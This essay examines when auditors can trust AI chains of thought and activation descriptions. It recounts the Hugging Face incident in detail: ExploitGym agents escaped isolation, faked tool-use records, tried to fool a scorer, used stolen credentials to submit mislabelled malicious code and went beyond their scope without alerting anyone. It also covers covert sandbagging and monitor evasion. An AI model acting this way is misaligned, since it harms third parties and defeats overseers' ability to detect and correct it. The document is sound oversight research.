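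| Information available | GPT-5.5 as predictor | Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictor | Claude Opus 4.8 as predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped, and the NLA made Gemini perform much worse. Giving Opus more descriptions or more chances to use the tools didn't change the result. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. They stated the cause outright for only 3 of the 479 changes that had made a difference.

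Descriptions could also mislead. In one task, Gemma looked up a streaming channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the predictor with access to them concluded that Gemma had produced the name itself and that changing the default would have no effect. Changing the default actually stopped Gemma from looking up "xqc". The predictor that read only the transcript had identified the default as the source of the name.

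This task differs from the successful audit of the altered Haiku model, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Karvonen and colleagues point out that narrow training often leaves a concept in the activations that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an unusual description stands out. When an ordinary model makes an ordinary mistake, the cause is often already in the prompt, and it is hard to tell which part mattered. Real audits can resemble either case. The behaviours in this study were also simpler than disabling a safeguard or deceiving a grader, which the activations might represent more clearly.

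The researchers also gave Opus descriptions of the behaviour in four of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' published cases, without the causes. In all four, Opus could guess the cause that the NLA had revealed, including the faulty training data behind the Russian replies. Guessing a cause afterwards is easier than discovering it during an audit, but Opus's success still weakens the claim that the auditors needed the NLA to form their hypotheses.

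In a post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues apply the result to Anthropic's safety reports. One report included the claim that a model that bypassed permissions had viewed doing so as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them without that belief, and the descriptions provide little evidence about whether that is true. They treat such causal claims as suggestive until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations. They also note that most published case studies do not show what an investigator could have concluded from the transcript alone.

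## When can an auditor rely on a readable representation?

An auditor relies on a representation to answer a particular question. For example, the chain of thought from the bank's model may be good evidence that the model misread an applicant's file but poor evidence about whether it used her postcode. How far the auditor can trust the text on a given question depends on five conditions.

An auditor can rely on readable text only if the system needs that text to do whatever she is looking for. Otherwise the system can do it without leaving a trace, like a network that predicts concepts on a side branch and gets its answer elsewhere. A model may also need to write down some of its work, but not the incriminating part. OpenAI tested this by giving GPT-6 Astra a mathematics problem to solve secretly alongside its main task. A monitor that saw everything and was looking for unrelated mathematics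 caught it every time. This is reassuring about work with recognisable steps, but less so about data theft, where the notes can look like those for a routine backup. Asking for fuller reasoning may not help, since Astra's monitorability did not seem to increase when OpenAI prompted it to be more monitorable.

The words or values must keep their ordinary meanings. If those meanings change, the auditor will misread a text that looks clear, just as anyone would who took "punk" literally in the translation network's English. A paraphrase test would miss a swap like that, so the auditor has to compare the words with something outside the text, such as the applicant's file.

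An auditor can rely on a readable representation only if training did not reward the system for hiding the behaviour she is looking for. When a reward on the text conflicts with the reward for the task, the evidence can disappear from the text while the behaviour continues, as happened with Baker and colleagues' coding model. The auditor then cannot tell from the text whether the model has stopped cheating.

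To rely on a readable representation, an auditor has to know how the developer trained the system, because text with no sign of misbehavior doesn't show whether training rewarded the system for leaving such signs out. She also has to see the original text, because a summary or a selection of transcripts made by the company under audit can omit the passage that reveals misbehavior.

The auditor also needs other evidence that could contradict the text, such as the system's actions, its activations or the outcome. In the loan example, the applicant's file showed that the employment value was wrong. Without such evidence, the auditor cannot tell an accurate account from a convincing invention. The check fails if the system can alter that evidence, which is a concern with agents that can access their own logs.

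### The Hugging Face inquiry

The inquiry into the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how these conditions apply in practice. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent must use one specified weakness to break into a target program and retrieve a secret string, called a flag. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

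A year earlier, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) had suggested that investigators could use chains of thought to identify the causes of incidents like this. OpenAI let two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research work on its premises for six days. They wrote a joint report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the original chains of thought.

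The reasoning explained behaviour that would otherwise have been baffling. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. As far as METR could tell, they could have submitted it and received a perfect score. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to deceive the scoring system. Their chains of thought show that they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed, wrongly, that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by the wrong method. An investigator could have worked out some of this from the messages, which also described the scorer as strict, but would have needed the chains of thought to see how individual agents used this belief to decide what to do.

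The chains of thought also indicated whom the agents were trying to deceive. Some agents had learned to fake entries in the record of their own tool use. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' reasoning about altering transcripts was always about the automated scorer, although the fake entries on their own look like an attempt to hide from OpenAI's staff. Reasoning about evading people was rare and weak. The agents' actions provide further evidence. One agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under the label "CI diagnostics", which would have misled a person reviewing the code whatever the agent wrote in its reasoning.

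Many agents acknowledged that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote that an "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. An auditor with only the action logs could not have told this agent from one that had misunderstood its instructions. The logs would also have shown that no agent alerted a human, but not that only three to six agents appear to have considered it. That count may be too low, because an agent can decide not to alert anyone without writing about it.

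The investigators used software to label the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. The software labeled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. It labeled learning about the scorer as the main reason for about 60 agents, and finding solutions or records as the main reason for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail.

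An agent's stated motive may also not be the cause of its behavior. The obvious test would be to rerun the agents, tell some of them that the scorer checks only the flag, and see whether those agents still attack. The investigators could not do this because about 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. For the same reason, nobody outside OpenAI could test how much that model could plan without writing anything down.

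### How well the inquiry met the conditions

The investigators read original chains of thought, which OpenAI attested were unredacted, but they needed three visits to get the right ones. By the second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They tried to trace 15 messages about the attack to their authors and found only three in this set. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set contained about 30% of the relevant activity.

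For the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts found by a simple search for the message board's name, some of which the investigators already had. The investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had produced them, and another six to a likely author. They did not discover until this visit that agents had successfully faked parts of their transcripts. Their earlier access to original reasoning had not been enough, because the company had chosen a narrow sample of it.

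At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained faked tool use. In one, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the record shows "SPOOFTEST", and the agent then celebrates its success in its reasoning. The reasoning helped to expose a false record of actions, whereas auditors usually worry about false reasoning. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

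The agents mostly used words with their ordinary meanings, but they had also developed a lot of jargon. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen its flag too early, and "oracle" seems to have meant the information that a risky experiment could provide. The investigators learned most of these terms from context. They thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a project until their third visit, when they found out it was an agent's name. Where they paraphrase the agents' reasoning, they put brackets around the parts they were unsure they had understood.

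The investigators learned least about training. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen, and OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators searched for agents planning to manipulate their chains of thought to fool the scorer, and found none. The agents generally seemed unconcerned that a scorer might read their reasoning. METR suggests that they may have learned this because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, but adds that they could have got the idea from the ExploitGym paper. This result is encouraging, but the search would have missed any agents that manipulated their chains of thought without writing about it.

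Most of the transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents under investigation. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Its summary of the mislabelled code case did not make clear that the label was deceptive, and it missed some of the faked tool use. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies but were not confident that they would have noticed any. An auditor who has to rely on an unreliable reader can therefore be misled even when the text meets all five conditions.

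The public has less evidence to rely on. The investigators quoted more than 100 passages of original reasoning in their private report to OpenAI, but OpenAI limited the published version to 30. The investigators also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

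Someone also has to act on what the text reveals. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on OpenAI's technical report, highlights the report's disclosure that an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board in late May and neither intervened nor told anyone more senior. OpenAI maintains in the report that the safeguards on its released products would have detected the attack. The outside investigators did not test this, but they thought OpenAI's cybersecurity filters, which were off for the evaluation, would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions.

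### Finding a problem and ruling one out

The inquiry was much better at establishing what agents had done and thought than at showing that something had not happened. An auditor can often find a problem from an incomplete text, because one clear admission can start an investigation. To rule a problem out, the auditor has to know that the text would have shown it.

Suppose that 10% of lending models secretly use postcodes. An auditor reads a batch of reasoning from one model. If the model uses postcodes, there is a 5% chance that the batch contains an apparent admission, and if it doesn't, the chance is 0.1%. After reading an admission, she should put the probability that the model uses postcodes at

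(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.001) ≈ 85%

If the batch contains no admission, the probability is

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.999) ≈ 9.6%

A mention of postcodes in the text can raise the auditor's suspicion from 10% to 85%, but the absence of one hardly lowers it. Reading more batches helps if each has an independent 5% chance of mentioning postcodes, because the chance of seeing no mention in 100 batches would then be only about 0.6%. It doesn't help if training has taught the model never to mention them, and the auditor can't tell from the text alone which is the case.

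An auditor also needs a large enough sample. Investigators looked for agents that thought the Hugging Face attack was an intended part of their task and found none, but they checked only 10 to 30 transcripts. Even with 30, as many as one agent in ten might have thought so, because a random sample of 30 would still miss all of those agents about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04).

A developer who wants to release a system has to make the harder kind of claim. In many safety-critical industries, companies do this with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Debate about how to write one for the most advanced AI systems began only recently.

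*A Concrete Roadmap*, the 2025 proposal for safety cases based on chain-of-thought monitoring, requires the developer to show that the model lacks dangerous capabilities when it can't write out its reasoning, and that a monitor would detect any dangerous capability that does depend on writing. The first claim has become harder to support for Astra, which can do far more without writing out its reasoning than its predecessors could. The second requires nearly all of the five conditions to hold at once.

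Sandbagging undermines both. Developers show that a model lacks a capability by testing it and seeing it fail, but this works only if the model was trying. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform covertly, it could do so without alerting even monitors designed to detect sandbagging. OpenAI concluded in the system card that if Astra tried this, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The test is no evidence that Astra underperforms of its own accord. But a safety case has to rule out that possibility, and a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities can no longer do so by itself.

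Reading actions as well as reasoning helps with many other kinds of misbehaviour. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, Astra sometimes evaded monitors that read only its chain of thought, but monitors that also read its actions were much harder to evade. A model that sandbags, however, may take no suspicious action, since a deliberately wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. An auditor could still look for inconsistent results, such as a model failing an easy task and then solving a harder version of it.

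OpenAI considers Astra's own alignment the main protection against harm. It treats monitoring as a way to see misbehaviour and as an additional layer of defence, and does not rest its argument for releasing the model on it. This is sensible given the test results, but less informative chains of thought are still a problem. OpenAI says that chains of thought have been important to its understanding of misalignment in its models, so making them less informative weakens the evidence that Astra is aligned.

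Narrower claims are easier to certify. If the bank applies a published rule to four coarsely rounded values, an auditor can certify that final step, even though she can't certify that the model reads every file without bias.

### Commitments, standards and law

OpenAI says it is still committed to maintaining monitorability, and warns that further declines like Astra's would probably soon make it much less confident that it could detect many forms of misalignment. It has not said how far monitorability could fall before it would hold a model back. Without a threshold measured with the same tests on every model, nobody outside the company could tell whether it had broken the commitment.

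In 2025, Korbak and colleagues called for developers to agree on standard evaluations of monitorability, publish the results with each model, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release it. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer might release an earlier version of the model. A developer who chose an architecture without a readable chain of thought would explain that decision publicly.

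They thought a developer might reasonably train on the chain of thought if doing so greatly improved a model's alignment and only slightly reduced monitorability, so they did not want an unconditional promise to protect it. That is fair in principle, but the developer has to show that alignment really improved, and the usual evidence includes the text that the training altered. A standard should therefore require evidence that doesn't depend on the chain of thought before allowing the exception.

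*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues from a legal perspective that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise it. The paper cites the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, including one in which Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department. The police would receive the same tip whether the agent was confused, believed it was in a simulation or meant to deceive them. Readable reasoning could help distinguish these cases, and so help decide what the developer should have foreseen or prevented.

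Legal pressure could also make the chain of thought less reliable as evidence. Korbak and colleagues made no recommendation on whether developers should show it to users. They feared that showing it would put developers under legal and reputational pressure to train it to look safe. Developers would face similar pressure if embarrassing reasoning increased their liability in court and missing reasoning did not. Requiring them to preserve the original reasoning and training records, and to disclose both after an incident, would be less likely to create this pressure than penalizing them for what the reasoning contains.

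Investigators would also need a right of access. OpenAI set or negotiated the scope, the 30-passage limit and the redactions in the Hugging Face inquiry. A LessWrong reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for demanding these terms and suggested that legislation should compel companies to submit to investigation after sufficiently severe incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future inquiries to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. These questions bear directly on the condition about training, on which the July inquiry had the least information. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

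The case for using activations and behaviour alongside the chain of thought is much stronger than the case for replacing it with them. OpenAI is investigating monitors based on activations as an alternative, but the available tools for describing activations make many false claims and have not yet been shown to add much to a transcript. Behaviour is firmer evidence of what a system did, and Astra's actions are easier to monitor than its predecessor's. But a monitor that sees only actions may miss a harmful plan until the system has begun to carry it out, and actions alone often don't reveal the reason for them. Korbak and colleagues suggest combining text and activations by checking whether the words a monitor flags as important also stand out in the model's activations.

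### The incentive to give up legibility

A developer that lets its model do more of its work without writing it down can offer faster answers and may spend less on computation. Its competitors then have to match its prices or performance. The developer gets most of these benefits, while much of the harm from undetected misbehaviour falls on others, as it did on Hugging Face.

Suppose a company would save $10 million by giving up readable reasoning in its models. It would lose $6 million because it would find faults in those models more slowly, and the expected harm to outsiders would rise by $8 million. The company would gain $4 million overall, but the company and outsiders together would lose $4 million. If the company's own losses were $12 million instead, it would keep the reasoning readable even without a rule requiring it.

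Those who expect developers to protect legibility out of self-interest are in effect assuming that the second case holds, and they have some evidence. Developers use chains of thought to detect when a model is cheating in training and to find out what went wrong after an incident. In its response to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it was investing significantly more computing power in chain-of-thought monitoring so that it could intervene sooner. This suggests that the company sees some value in the text.

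The argument has limits, though. As chains of thought become less informative, they become less useful to the developer, who then has less incentive to protect them. A developer can also find most of its bugs using text that reveals a problem only some of the time, but a safety case would need text that does so far more reliably. And monitorability can fall as a side effect of better pretraining, so keeping it may require extra spending that competitors might avoid, such as running a smaller model that reasons for longer.

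A shared standard would help because each company could accept that drawback knowing its main rivals had accepted it too. But the standard would bind only the companies that adopted it, and if it covered only architecture, it would miss most of the ways monitorability has declined so far. Outsiders would also need the raw reasoning and the training records to check compliance, and in July even invited investigators received only the raw reasoning.
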